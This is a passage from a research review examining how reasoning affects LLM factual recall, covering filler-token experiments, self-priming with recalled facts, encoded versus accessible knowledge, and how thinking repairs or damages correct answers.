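where both sums run from k = 1 to 100. Values of k above 70 carry about half of the weight, and accuracy on a single attempt carries one part in 5,050. Ω was larger for the weaker models and on SimpleQA-Verified, where direct answers were less accurate. Part of this pattern follows from the definition. Dividing by the score without thinking makes the same absolute gain count for more when that score is low.

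The near-doubling of pass@k for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified may also be partly due to the sampling settings. With thinking off, the sampler drew only from the most likely tokens that together held 80% of the probability. With thinking on, the cutoff was 95%. The stricter cutoff makes unlikely answers harder to sample, which could lower pass@100 without thinking. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the model used in all the later experiments, had the same settings in both modes.

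Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that questions with several parts benefit most from reasoning, although they should if reasoning helps mainly by breaking questions into parts. They compared the complex questions in SimpleQA-Verified, those labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning, with the rest, and the confidence intervals for Ω overlapped. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the interval for the complex questions included zero. There were few complex questions, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

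Recall can be the main difficulty even when a question has a complicated answer. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) asked models for lists of three to ten facts, such as the songs that received a certain award nomination. The best model scored below 37% without thinking. Thinking consistently improved factual accuracy, and supplying the relevant Wikipedia page brought large gains for every model. The models could organise the facts when they had them but often failed to recall them.

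### How much meaningless text can do

Reasoning may help more through its length than its content, because a longer text gives a model more computation before it answers. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash answer after reasoning as usual, then answer again with that reasoning replaced by the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length.

Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. To control for the effect of thinking mode itself, the experimenters kept thinking on but included the phrase only once. Accuracy was lower than with the full-length filler, so the length of the text mattered.

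In one example, the model had to give the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, it answered 2019. With its normal reasoning, it only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run, but it then gave the correct year, 2018. It also answered correctly after the long filler, but not after a single "Let me think."

A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and later tokens can use the internal results of earlier ones. Filler therefore gives the model more positions where it can do computation on the question. Filler cannot lengthen the chain of steps as real reasoning can, because the experimenters choose every word and the model never writes down an intermediate result to build on. This extra computation may not explain the whole gain. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points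 out that inserted tokens also change the positions of other tokens and the model's pattern of attention.

On SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k rose as filler lengthened the input to 2,048 tokens, then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall on other tasks. No amount of filler matched the pass@k of normal reasoning.

On a single attempt, however, filler came close to the accuracy of normal reasoning. The figure for normal reasoning comes from a separate experiment, described below, in which Gekhman and colleagues left out a few questions.

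| Gemini-2.5-Flash, single attempt | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler in place of reasoning | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Normal reasoning (975 and 961 questions) | 27.9% | 56.9% |

At face value, filler produced 77% of the gain from reasoning on SimpleQA-Verified and 87% on EntityQuestions. The baselines do not match exactly, because the bottom row omits 25 questions from one set and 39 from the other. Even if the model answered every omitted question correctly with normal reasoning, filler would still account for 62% of the gain on SimpleQA-Verified and 75% on EntityQuestions. Some of the gain from filler may come from thinking mode itself, but most of the improvement in single answers did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

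### Recalled facts as cues

Gekhman and colleagues give more weight to the facts in the reasoning text. On simple questions, the model listed candidate answers, recalled related facts or described how it would search, and seldom wrote out a chain of deductions. Thinking of one concept can make related concepts easier for people to recall, an effect psychologists call priming. Gekhman and colleagues proposed that a model might prime itself similarly by writing down facts related to the question.

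To test this, they had Gemini-2.5-Pro extract the factual statements from each reasoning text. They removed statements that only repeated the question, then any that identified either the correct answer or the answer the model had given. Gemini-2.5-Flash then answered again, with the remaining facts either added to the prompt (thinking off) or substituted for its reasoning (thinking on). For each version, a control replaced the facts with meaningless text of similar length.

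The facts raised pass@k well above the controls in both versions. They worked better when they replaced the reasoning than when they were in the prompt, and on EntityQuestions they matched the full reasoning with far less text. The benefit with thinking off is the stronger evidence for priming, because it cannot come from a special advantage of thinking mode.

The filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the correct name could remain in the list as one candidate among several. Gekhman and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that removed every statement mentioning the answer. The benefit shrank but stayed well above the control, so the facts did more than give the model a name to copy.

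The main example from Gekhman and colleagues is a question about who was the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, the model wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed all ten kings and correctly answered Birendra. The model also named Birendra with thinking off when it was given the facts from that reasoning, without the statement that he was the tenth king. When given meaningless text instead, it named the seventh king. Gekhman and colleagues describe the earlier kings as stepping stones. But listing the kings in order also solves a counting problem, so this example may involve intermediate results as well as priming.

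Related facts recovered most of the gain in pass@k, and filler recovered most of the gain on a single attempt. Both can be true because the two effects can overlap, so their shares need not add up to 100%. Extra computation may be enough when the correct answer is already almost as likely as the model's top answer, but the model may need related facts to produce an answer it would otherwise almost never give. Gekhman and colleagues did not directly test whether the cases divide this way.

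Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, tested a similar idea by separating the model that recalls from the model that answers. They trained one model to add facts to a short, incomplete set of retrieved facts, then gave the result to a second model. With Qwen3-8B, the additions raised accuracy from 26.4% to 33.2% on average across three datasets that require combining facts, and from 50.9% to 59.7% on TriviaQA's single-fact questions. Because the second model's weights were fixed, the added facts must have caused the improvement. But the training rewarded additions that led to a correct answer, so the first model could also succeed by adding the answer itself. Qwen3-8B's ordinary thinking did just as well on TriviaQA, at 60.1%.

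### When the recalled facts are false

The cues a model generates for itself can be false. Gekhman and colleagues collected 100 reasoning texts per question and had Gemini-2.5-Flash use web search to check every fact extracted from them. They called a text clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false. They discarded texts with no facts and texts with facts that Gemini could not confirm or refute.

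On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of clean texts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. The checker was instructed to count a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so it may have mislabeled some true but obscure facts. Gekhman and colleagues checked 20 labels by hand and found no mistakes, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

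The gap could also arise because a model both makes more false statements and answers more questions wrongly on subjects it knows little about. To control for difficulty, Gekhman and colleagues compared clean and hallucinated texts for the same question. They used questions with at least ten texts of each kind, excluding those the model always or never answered correctly. They plotted the success rate after hallucinated texts against the rate after clean ones and fitted a line. If false facts made no difference and the rates contained no random error, the slope would be 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

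These slopes are weaker evidence than they appear, because random error in the horizontal measurement flattens a regression line. Suppose that false facts had no effect and that the questions' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. An ordinary regression would still give a slope of about 0.83 with ten clean texts per question, or about 0.94 with 30, instead of 1. The slope also doesn't measure the average difference between clean and hallucinated texts, which depends on the line's height as well.

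A simulation in the same study avoids this problem. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues calculated the chance of a correct answer when drawing at random from all the reasoning texts, from those that contained facts, and from those whose facts were all correct. They had to leave out questions that had no reasoning texts in one of these groups, so the earlier table has fewer questions for normal reasoning.

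| Reasoning texts drawn from | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All texts | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Texts that contain facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Texts whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Every row covers the same questions, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the gains. Requiring the facts to be correct added 1.1 points on SimpleQA-Verified and 1.4 on EntityQuestions. These averages include questions the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, where the choice of text could make little difference. They still suggest that much of the original gap came from differences between questions. The selection also relies on a web search, so a model could not get this improvement from its stored knowledge alone.

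Comparing texts for the same question still does not show that a false fact causes a wrong answer. A model might confuse two people at the start of its reasoning, and this confusion could lead to both the false facts and the wrong answer. It might also lean towards a wrong answer first and then write false facts that fit it. Longer texts are also more likely to include a false fact, and a model may write more when it is less likely to answer correctly. A causal test would have to change a fact while keeping the rest of the text the same.

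### Telling missing facts from inaccessible ones

The experiments so far rest on the assumption that the model had stored the facts it recalled. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this with WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They call a fact "encoded" if the model can reproduce it in a setting that resembles its training data, and "known" if the model can answer ordinary questions about it.

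One test fact was that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another group. To test encoding, the experimenters gave the model the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and had it continue the text. They also gave it the same passage followed by a question. The model passed if it succeeded on either version, with thinking off for both. To test knowledge, they asked, without the passage, who the bassist was and which band he had formed. They phrased each question two ways, and the model had to succeed on all four. It succeeded on a question if more than half of its gradable answers from eight attempts were correct.

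Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, five of which appear in the table below. The first three learned to reason during training, and the other two were prompted to reason. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Not known in either mode | Recovered by thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 58% |
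| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 64% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 91.1% | 45.0% | 19.2% | 26.9% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 34% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 21% |

The middle three columns cover only encoded facts, shown as percentages of all facts. GPT-5 had encoded nearly all the facts on the test but could recall less than two thirds of them without thinking. Across the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts that they had not encoded. For the strongest models, the 5–20% figure is based on very few facts, since Gemini-3-Pro failed to encode only about 40.

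The knowledge test is stricter than the encoding test, which widens the gap between encoding and knowledge. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the four knowledge questions, only 66% of facts would count as known. The encoding test is also lenient because the passage often contains many clues. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a model could guess from the passage, but they could not inspect what the models had stored. Like the priming experiment, the encoding test shows that related text can bring out an answer that a bare question does not.

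### Why thinking recovers these facts

Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. The simplest is that thinking makes answers more varied, so one of the eight is more likely to be right by chance. The model would then get more facts right at least once, but it wouldn't become consistently correct. In the models trained to think, thinking improved both. In three of the Gemma3 models, prompted reasoning produced more occasional successes but fewer consistent ones, which is what more varied answers would produce. GPT-4.1 showed modest gains in both.

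This contrast suggests that better recall may depend on training a model to think, not just prompting it to reason. The models also differ in size, training data and other respects, so Calderon and colleagues treat the pattern as only suggestive.

Another explanation is that the model infers the answer from related facts. For example, it might work out where Oasis first performed from other facts about Manchester and its music clubs. This should sometimes work for facts the model has not encoded, and thinking did recover a few of those. Calderon and colleagues favour the third explanation, that thinking helps a model find a fact it has already stored. This explains why thinking recovers encoded facts much more often than unencoded ones, and the questions do not require a chain of deductions. They acknowledge that the evidence does not rule out inference, because a model that lacks one fact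 may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. With Gemini-3-Pro, it raised recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts (those from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages) and by 11.3 points for popular ones (those from the most-visited fifth). Rare facts gained more because the model directly recalled only 63.3% of them, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones, which left more to recover. But each missing rare fact was harder to recover, and thinking recovered about 55% of them, compared with about 73% of the missing popular facts.

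Thinking also helps models answer questions that reverse the usual order of a fact. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order in Wikipedia and 74% when the question reversed that order. Thinking raised these figures by 12 and 19 points, correcting 70% to 73% of the failures in each case. Reversed questions were no harder when the models could choose from four options, which suggests that the models had stored the connection but had trouble producing the answer.

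The 40–65% recovery rate counts the facts that a model recalls only with thinking, but doesn't subtract the facts it loses. Calderon and colleagues mention that some facts become unknown when thinking is on, but don't say how many. Their categories don't show these cases, because a fact that the model knows directly stays in that group even if the model would get it wrong with thinking. For GPT-5, thinking would have to lose more than a third of the directly known facts to cancel out the gain, which seems unlikely. Smaller losses could cancel out the gain for a weaker model that reasons only when prompted.

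### Training a model to recall better

Models trained to reason on mathematics and code may not reason as well about facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) compared normal reasoning with an empty thinking block.

| Model | TriviaQA, empty block | TriviaQA, reasoning | Natural Questions, empty block | Natural Questions, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
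| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% | 60.1% | 24.6% | 30.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% | 55.1% | 23.1% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% | 12.7% | 6.8% | 7.4% |

Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and both tests were closed-book. The smallest model gained almost nothing, perhaps because it had stored fewer of the facts. Forcing an empty reasoning block on a model built to reason may also lower its accuracy, which would partly inflate the larger gains.

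Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised accuracy on these questions by a further 0.8 points on average across four models, including GPT-5.2. On the MATH benchmark, the same phrase slightly lowered accuracy for three of the four. Ma and Hewitt conclude that the models did not use their best reasoning for recall by default.

They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and did not score the reasoning. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. On SimpleQA, it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which was not statistically significant. These scores allow for differences in phrasing. Exact matches on TriviaQA rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, so the model also learned to give answers in the expected form.

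After training, the reasoning was slightly longer but not clearly better. The trained model often reached the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model wavered before giving a wrong name, while the trained model wrote "Rudyard Kipling" at once. The training may therefore have improved direct recall as well as, or instead of, the use of reasoning.

*Beyond Reasoning* shows that such training can improve recall without any reasoning text. The researchers rewarded models for correct direct answers and tested them on facts absent from the training questions. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.15% to 46.39% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 21.42% to 34.12% for Qwen2.5-7B. For all three models tested, training improved accuracy more than prompting the original model to reason did. The original models could already produce most of the answers given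 enough attempts, since the advantage of training narrowed greatly when each model had 256 attempts.

In the same study, there were some questions that the original model never answered correctly in 128 attempts. After training that did not cover those facts, its most likely response was correct for 6–13% of these questions. An answer that does not appear in 100 samples may therefore still be stored in the weights.

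### Access to stored knowledge

On single-fact questions, reasoning helps a model access facts it has already stored. The recalled facts add usable information because the model can extract the answer more easily from the question and those facts together than from the question alone. Reasoning cannot retrieve a fact that the weights do not store, although the model may sometimes infer it from other facts.

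The possible gain from reasoning therefore depends on how many facts a model has stored but cannot produce directly. In Calderon and colleagues' test, these made up about a third of all facts for GPT-5 and a quarter for Gemini-3-Pro. Training can shrink this group by improving direct recall, which leaves less for reasoning to recover.

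## How reasoning turns correct answers into wrong ones

When a model already answers a question correctly without reasoning, reasoning can't improve its accuracy on that question but can reduce it. Gekhman and colleagues found that wrong answers were more common after reasoning that contained false facts than after reasoning that didn't. However, they compared reasoning texts only with one another, so their audit doesn't show how often the model would have been right without reasoning. To count how often reasoning turns a correct answer into a wrong one, researchers have to ask the same model the same questions with and without reasoning.

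### Repaired and damaged answers

Wang and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and recorded whether each model answered each TriviaQA question correctly with thinking off and with thinking on. A judge model compared each answer with the reference answer, so a correct name counted even if the wording differed. The table shows the results as shares of all questions.

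| Model | Wrong in both modes | Repaired by thinking | Damaged by thinking | Right in both modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.98% | 12.32% | 5.38% | 19.32% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.06% | 12.15% | 5.83% | 33.96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.08% | 11.74% | 7.50% | 44.68% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.43% | 10.45% | 6.75% | 52.36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.60% | 10.22% | 6.27% | 54.92% |

Thinking corrected more answers than it made wrong at every model size. For Qwen3-8B, it made nearly two thirds as many answers wrong as it corrected. Always picking the better of the model's two answers, one with thinking and one without, would give 63.92% accuracy, compared with 56.42% for thinking every time.

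For the same model, the repair rate R is 11.74 / (36.08 + 11.74), or 24.6%, and the damage rate D is 7.50 / (7.50 + 44.68), or 14.4%, which puts the break-even accuracy at 63.1%. The same calculation for the other models gives:

| Model | Direct accuracy | R | D | Break-even accuracy | Net effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.7% | 16.4% | 21.8% | 42.9% | +6.94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.8% | 20.2% | 14.7% | 57.9% | +6.32 |
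| Qwen3-8B | 52.2% | 24.6% | 14.4% | 63.1% | +4.24 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.1% | 25.6% | 11.4% | 69.1% | +3.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.2% | 26.3% | 10.2% | 72.0% | +3.95 |

Larger models corrected a larger share of their wrong answers and changed a smaller share of their right answers to wrong ones, so the break-even accuracy rises with size. One model's rates are therefore a poor predictor of how much another model gains from thinking. The 8B model's rates predict a gain of only 0.7 points for the 32B model, which actually gained nearly 4.

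The rates also depend on the questions. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions), on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and on GSM8K. The rates for Qwen3-4B were:

| Dataset | Direct accuracy | R | D | Break-even accuracy | Net effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 17.1% | 6.1% | 18.1% | 25.2% | +1.97 |
| NQ-Open | 29.5% | 12.7% | 18.7% | 40.5% | +3.44 |
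| TriviaQA | 39.8% | 20.2% | 14.7% | 57.9% | +6.32 |
| GSM8K | 87.3% | 63.1% | 1.2% | 98.2% | +7.01 |

Thinking helped most on the dataset with the highest direct accuracy, where it would have helped least if R and D were constant. Wang and colleagues point out that the steps of a mathematics problem follow from the facts in the question, whereas a factual question gives the model little to check a mistaken memory against. Both modes probably also involved some written working on GSM8K, since models often show their working on mathematics even with thinking off.

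Thinking sometimes damaged about as many answers as it repaired. On NQ-Open, it repaired 9.42% of Qwen3-8B's answers and damaged 8.12%. On PopQA, it repaired 4.09% of the smallest model's answers and damaged 4.10%.

### How much of the damage is chance

Some damage and repair would occur by chance even if the two modes were identical, and the tables have no control for this. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p in either mode, the chances of damage and repair are both p(1 − p).

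The amount of damage expected from chance alone depends on how unsure the model is. It is zero for questions that the model always or never gets right, and 25% for questions it gets right half the time (p = 0.5). If Qwen3-8B had a 50% chance of answering correctly on 30% of the TriviaQA questions and were fully consistent on the rest, chance alone would produce damage on 7.5% of all questions, equal to the measured figure.

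In general, a question has one probability of a correct direct answer, p_N, and another of a correct answer with thinking, p_T. Averaged over all questions,

damaged share = average of p_N(1 − p_T)

repaired share = average of (1 − p_N)p_T

net effect = average of (p_T − p_N).

Chance adds the same amount to the damaged and repaired shares, so it cancels out in the net effect. Qwen3-8B's gain of 4.24 points is therefore sound, but the values of R and D are probably too high.

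The 63.92% ceiling has the same problem, because it assumes that someone sees both answers and picks the right one. A person who has to choose a mode before seeing the answers can do no better than the larger of p_N and p_T on each question, averaged across questions. With two identical modes and p = 0.5 on every question, picking between finished answers would give 75% accuracy, while choosing a mode would give 50%.

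Repeated sampling would show how much of the apparent damage from reasoning is real. With many answers per question in each mode, researchers could estimate p_N and p_T and find the questions on which thinking reliably lowers accuracy. A second batch of direct answers would show how often answers change when the mode stays the same.

Wang and colleagues did part of this work when they built a training set. They sampled six answers in each mode to 76,523 TriviaQA questions. For Qwen3-4B, they kept a question if thinking was right all six times and direct answering never was, or if direct answering was right at least five more times than thinking. This left 5,660 questions, or 7.4%. If the two modes were equally likely to be right on every question, chance would produce at most about 260 of these on average, so most of them must reflect a real difference between the modes. Wang and colleagues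 report only the total for both directions, so we don't know how many questions thinking reliably makes the model get wrong.

For Qwen3-8B, they kept a question even if direct answering led by only three answers out of six, so chance matters more. In the hypothetical case above, with a 50% chance on 30% of the questions, luck would account for about 1,750 of the 5,721 questions kept.

### Training a model to do less damage

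Wang and colleagues used these questions in a training method called MARGO, which is meant to make reasoning spoil fewer correct answers while still fixing wrong ones. It builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that makes a response more likely if it scores above the average for a group of responses to the same question, and less likely if it scores below. Normally every response in the group includes reasoning, but each MARGO group has six responses with reasoning and two direct answers.

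A correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, with a small bonus for correct formatting. Suppose two of the six thinking responses are right, and so are both direct answers. The thinking responses alone average −0.33, so a wrong one is 0.67 below average. MARGO uses the average of the whole group, which is 0, so the same response is 1 below average and training discourages it more strongly.

If μ_T and μ_N are the expected scores with and without thinking, and α is the share of thinking responses in the group (0.75 here), a thinking response with score r is above or below average by

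(r − μ_T) + (1 − α)(μ_T − μ_N).

The first term compares the response with other thinking responses. The second term is negative when thinking does worse than answering directly.

Wang and colleagues compared MARGO with methods that choose a mode for each question. One used a separate classifier that took only the question as input. In the other two, the model itself learned to choose, either by imitating examples or through reinforcement learning. The table shows average accuracy on six factual benchmarks.

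| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 20.29% | 25.72% |
| Always think | 22.81% | 27.59% |
| Separate classifier chooses the mode | 21.49% | 26.63% |
| Model chooses, trained on examples | 20.96% | 25.85% |
| Model chooses, reinforcement learning | 22.94% | 27.64% |
| Always think, ordinary GRPO | 23.31% | 27.92% |
| MARGO, thinking on | 25.49% | 29.57% |

The best mode-selection method barely beat thinking every time, and the other two did worse. Much of the apparent room for improvement may have come from chance, and a method can only learn to exploit stable differences between the modes. The methods may also have failed to predict the stable differences that do exist.

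MARGO had the highest accuracy on all six benchmarks, although more than a third of its average gain over ordinary thinking came from SimpleQA-Verified. Accuracy there rose from 4.1% to 10.0% for the smaller model and from 4.6% to 9.0% for the larger one. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose slightly. Reasoning length changed by no more than about 5%, so shorter reasoning cannot explain the improvement. The improvement depended on the choice of training questions. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 5,660 random TriviaQA questions instead, its average accuracy was 22.85%, almost the same as before training.

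The reason MARGO works is less clear. Wang and colleagues credit the comparison between modes, but the second term in the formula lowers the scores of all thinking responses to a question by the same amount. This doesn't favour any of them over the others, and in the basic form of the algorithm the effect cancels out on average. The model also can't respond by thinking less often, because the prompt sets the mode. Two other features could explain the gain. GRPO divides by the spread of scores in the group, so adding direct answers changes how much weight each question gets. Direct answers and reasoning also train the same model parameters, so better direct recall could carry over to reasoning. Training on both kinds of response but averaging their scores separately would show whether the comparison between modes matters.

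### Losing the answer partway through

*Thinking Past the Answer* examines the answers a model would have given at earlier points in its reasoning, because the final answer alone doesn't show when the model went wrong. The researchers split each reasoning text into steps at its line breaks and cut it off after every step. They added the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", followed by the start of a final answer, to force the model to commit to an answer. If at least one of these early answers was correct but the final answer was wrong, they counted the case as "harmful overthinking". If the final answer was also correct, they called the extra reasoning "verbose".

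Harmful overthinking is a broader category than damage. It includes questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning but got wrong after reasoning, and questions that it got wrong without reasoning, solved partway through its reasoning and then got wrong again. The table shows results for two models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and on the 2025 AIME.

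| Model and test | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopped at first correct answer | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Nobody could use the stopping rule in the fourth column in practice, because it requires knowing the correct answer. Its advantage over full reasoning equals the rate of harmful overthinking by definition, so the last two columns are not separate evidence.

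The GPQA rates probably overstate how often a model had solved a question and then switched to a wrong answer. Qwen3 wrote 125 steps per question on average, and each step gave it another chance to name the right option. Five random guesses among four options would include the correct one 76% of the time. A model that switches between options will therefore often name the right one at some point without having worked out the answer.

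The researchers respond that lucky guesses cannot fully explain harmful overthinking, because it was more common on open-ended questions, where guessing rarely works. In their tests with images, it affected 24% of the open-ended questions that the models solved at some point and 11% of the multiple-choice ones. The AIME results support this argument, since each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. But the exam has only 30 problems, so a rate of 33.3% is about ten problems.

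In the image tests, the probability that a model was still correct fell to about 20% about 100 steps after its first correct answer. Only very long reasoning texts continue for that many steps, and models tend to write those on questions they find difficult, so the figure doesn't imply that a typical correct answer has an 80% chance of being lost. The same selection effect complicates studies of reasoning length.

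The researchers tested a rule that ended the reasoning once the answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps, but stopping earlier did not solve the problem.

| Stopping rule | Average steps | Accuracy | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| Same answer for five steps | 8.9 | 64.3% | 18.4% |
| Same answer for two steps | 5.1 | 63.2% | 14.1% |

Accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points, so the rule cut off more useful reasoning than harmful reasoning. The reported increase in harmful overthinking is doubtful. If a model reaches the correct answer at any point in its reasoning, the question counts as either correct or harmful overthinking, so the last two columns should add up to the share of questions the model ever got right. That sum rises from 76.6% without the rule to 82.7% with the five-step rule, but cutting a text short cannot add correct answers to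 it. The runs may have used different reasoning texts.

The researchers also classified the main error in 4,842 harmful cases from the image tests. They gave another model the full text and the part up to the last correct answer, and had it label the error as visual, logical or a miscalculation. Depending on the model and benchmark, visual errors made up 18% to 74% of cases and logical errors 21% to 71%. Calculation errors never exceeded 21% of cases and were never the most common kind.

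In one visual error, a model correctly counted six missing bricks, then misread one side of the picture and changed its answer to five. In a logical error, a model was asked which animal would become less common if gulls disappeared. It first answered krill, which was correct, then switched to herring, although it wrote in its explanation that herring would increase. The broad "logical" category covers contradictions, irrelevant detours and any change of answer without new evidence. These labels describe errors but don't show that a particular false step caused a wrong answer. To show that, researchers have to insert errors deliberately.

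Wang and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in text-only factual questions. When reasoning turned a correct answer into a wrong one, it often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". They suggest that the model had stored the fact but its confidence in it fell during reasoning. These phrases could be just as common when the model corrects a mistake, so they would predict this kind of error only if they were less common in those cases.

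### Higher average accuracy, lower consistency

Testing each question many times can reveal damage that average accuracy doesn't show. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School asked models each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, 25 times per prompt (*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, 2025). They requested only the answer in one prompt and added "Think step by step" in another. They measured average accuracy and the share of questions that a model got right all 25 times.

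Average accuracy rose for five models without built-in reasoning, by between 4.4 points (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) and 13.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash). But the share of questions answered correctly every time rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change significantly for GPT-4o, and fell for the other three models. The largest fall was 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a net loss of 34 of the 198 questions.

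Average accuracy and the number of perfect records can move in opposite directions because a single mistake ruins a perfect record. A model with a 97% chance of answering a question correctly has only a 47% chance of getting it right 25 times out of 25. Suppose that reasoning lowers the chance of a correct answer from 100% to 97% on an easy question and raises it from 20% to 60% on a hard one. Average accuracy rises from 60% to 78.5%, but the expected number of perfect records falls from 1 to 0.47.

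These results provide some of the control that the one-answer comparison lacks. If the two prompts were equally reliable on every question, they would produce about the same number of perfect records. Gemini 1.5 Pro must have become less reliable on at least 34 questions that it had answered correctly every time. The loss on each question could still be small, and it would matter most to someone who needs the same correct answer every time.

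The study also tested three models with built-in reasoning. Adding "Think step by step" raised average accuracy by about 3 points for o3-mini and o4-mini and lowered it by 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose share of perfect records fell by 13.1 points. These models reason with or without the added prompt, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of reasoning itself. All the models in the study are also old. In September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its main index because the best models had saturated it.

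### Observing a situation and predicting what follows

Reasoning may help with one part of a task and hurt another. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HalluWorld* using simulated worlds, where a program can check every answer against the true state. In one group of tests, a model read descriptions of rooms on a grid that contained objects, locked doors, fire or rising water. It then answered perception questions about what was in a room and causal questions about why something had happened or what would happen next, such as which squares the water would cover.

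| Share of answers that were false | Perception, thinking off | Perception, thinking on | Causal, thinking off | Causal, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 1.1% | 19.7% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7% | 1.7% | 20.1% | 25.2% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps with perception because the model can reread the description carefully. But to predict an outcome, the model has to work out intermediate states, and longer reasoning gives it more opportunities to invent one.

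In their other results, reasoning lowered the causal error rate or barely changed it. GPT-5.5's rate in the same worlds stayed between 24.5% and 25.9% whether it reasoned a great deal or not at all. On one of the hardest causal levels, which combined fire, flooding and a notice with false information, reasoning lowered Claude Sonnet's error rate from 56.1% to 38.5%. Reasoning also reduced causal errors in chess, from 43% to 1% for GPT-5.5 and from 49% to 44% for Claude Sonnet. On questions about long records of computer commands, Claude Sonnet's causal error rate fell from 10.4% without reasoning to 4.7% with the largest reasoning budget. The harm appeared only in Claude models in the grid worlds, so it may come from something specific to those puzzles.

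### When the model does not know the answer

When a model doesn't have an answer and cannot work it out, the best response is "I don't know." Reasoning can reveal that the information is missing, or it can produce a plausible guess. Such guesses do not count as damage, because the direct answer was not correct either, but they can mislead a user who cannot tell a guess from a known fact.

Liu and colleagues' tests with command records included 104 questions of this kind, for which the records often lacked enough evidence for a definite answer. GPT-5.5 handled 80.8% of these correctly without reasoning, 77.9% with a low reasoning budget, 76.9% with a medium one and 84.3% with a high one. The drops at the low and medium budgets amount to only three or four questions and could easily be chance, though Liu and colleagues interpret them as a sign that reasoning interferes with admitting uncertainty.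 Claude Sonnet improved slightly with reasoning, from 58.7% to between 61.5% and 64.4%. Reasoning made little difference on these questions overall, although it clearly helped both models on the other types.

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about things that do not exist. They recombined parts of real names to create more than 62,000 fake ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Some prompts asked whether the thing existed. Others assumed it did and asked what it meant, when it began or where it happened. An answer that treated the made-up thing as real counted as a hallucination.

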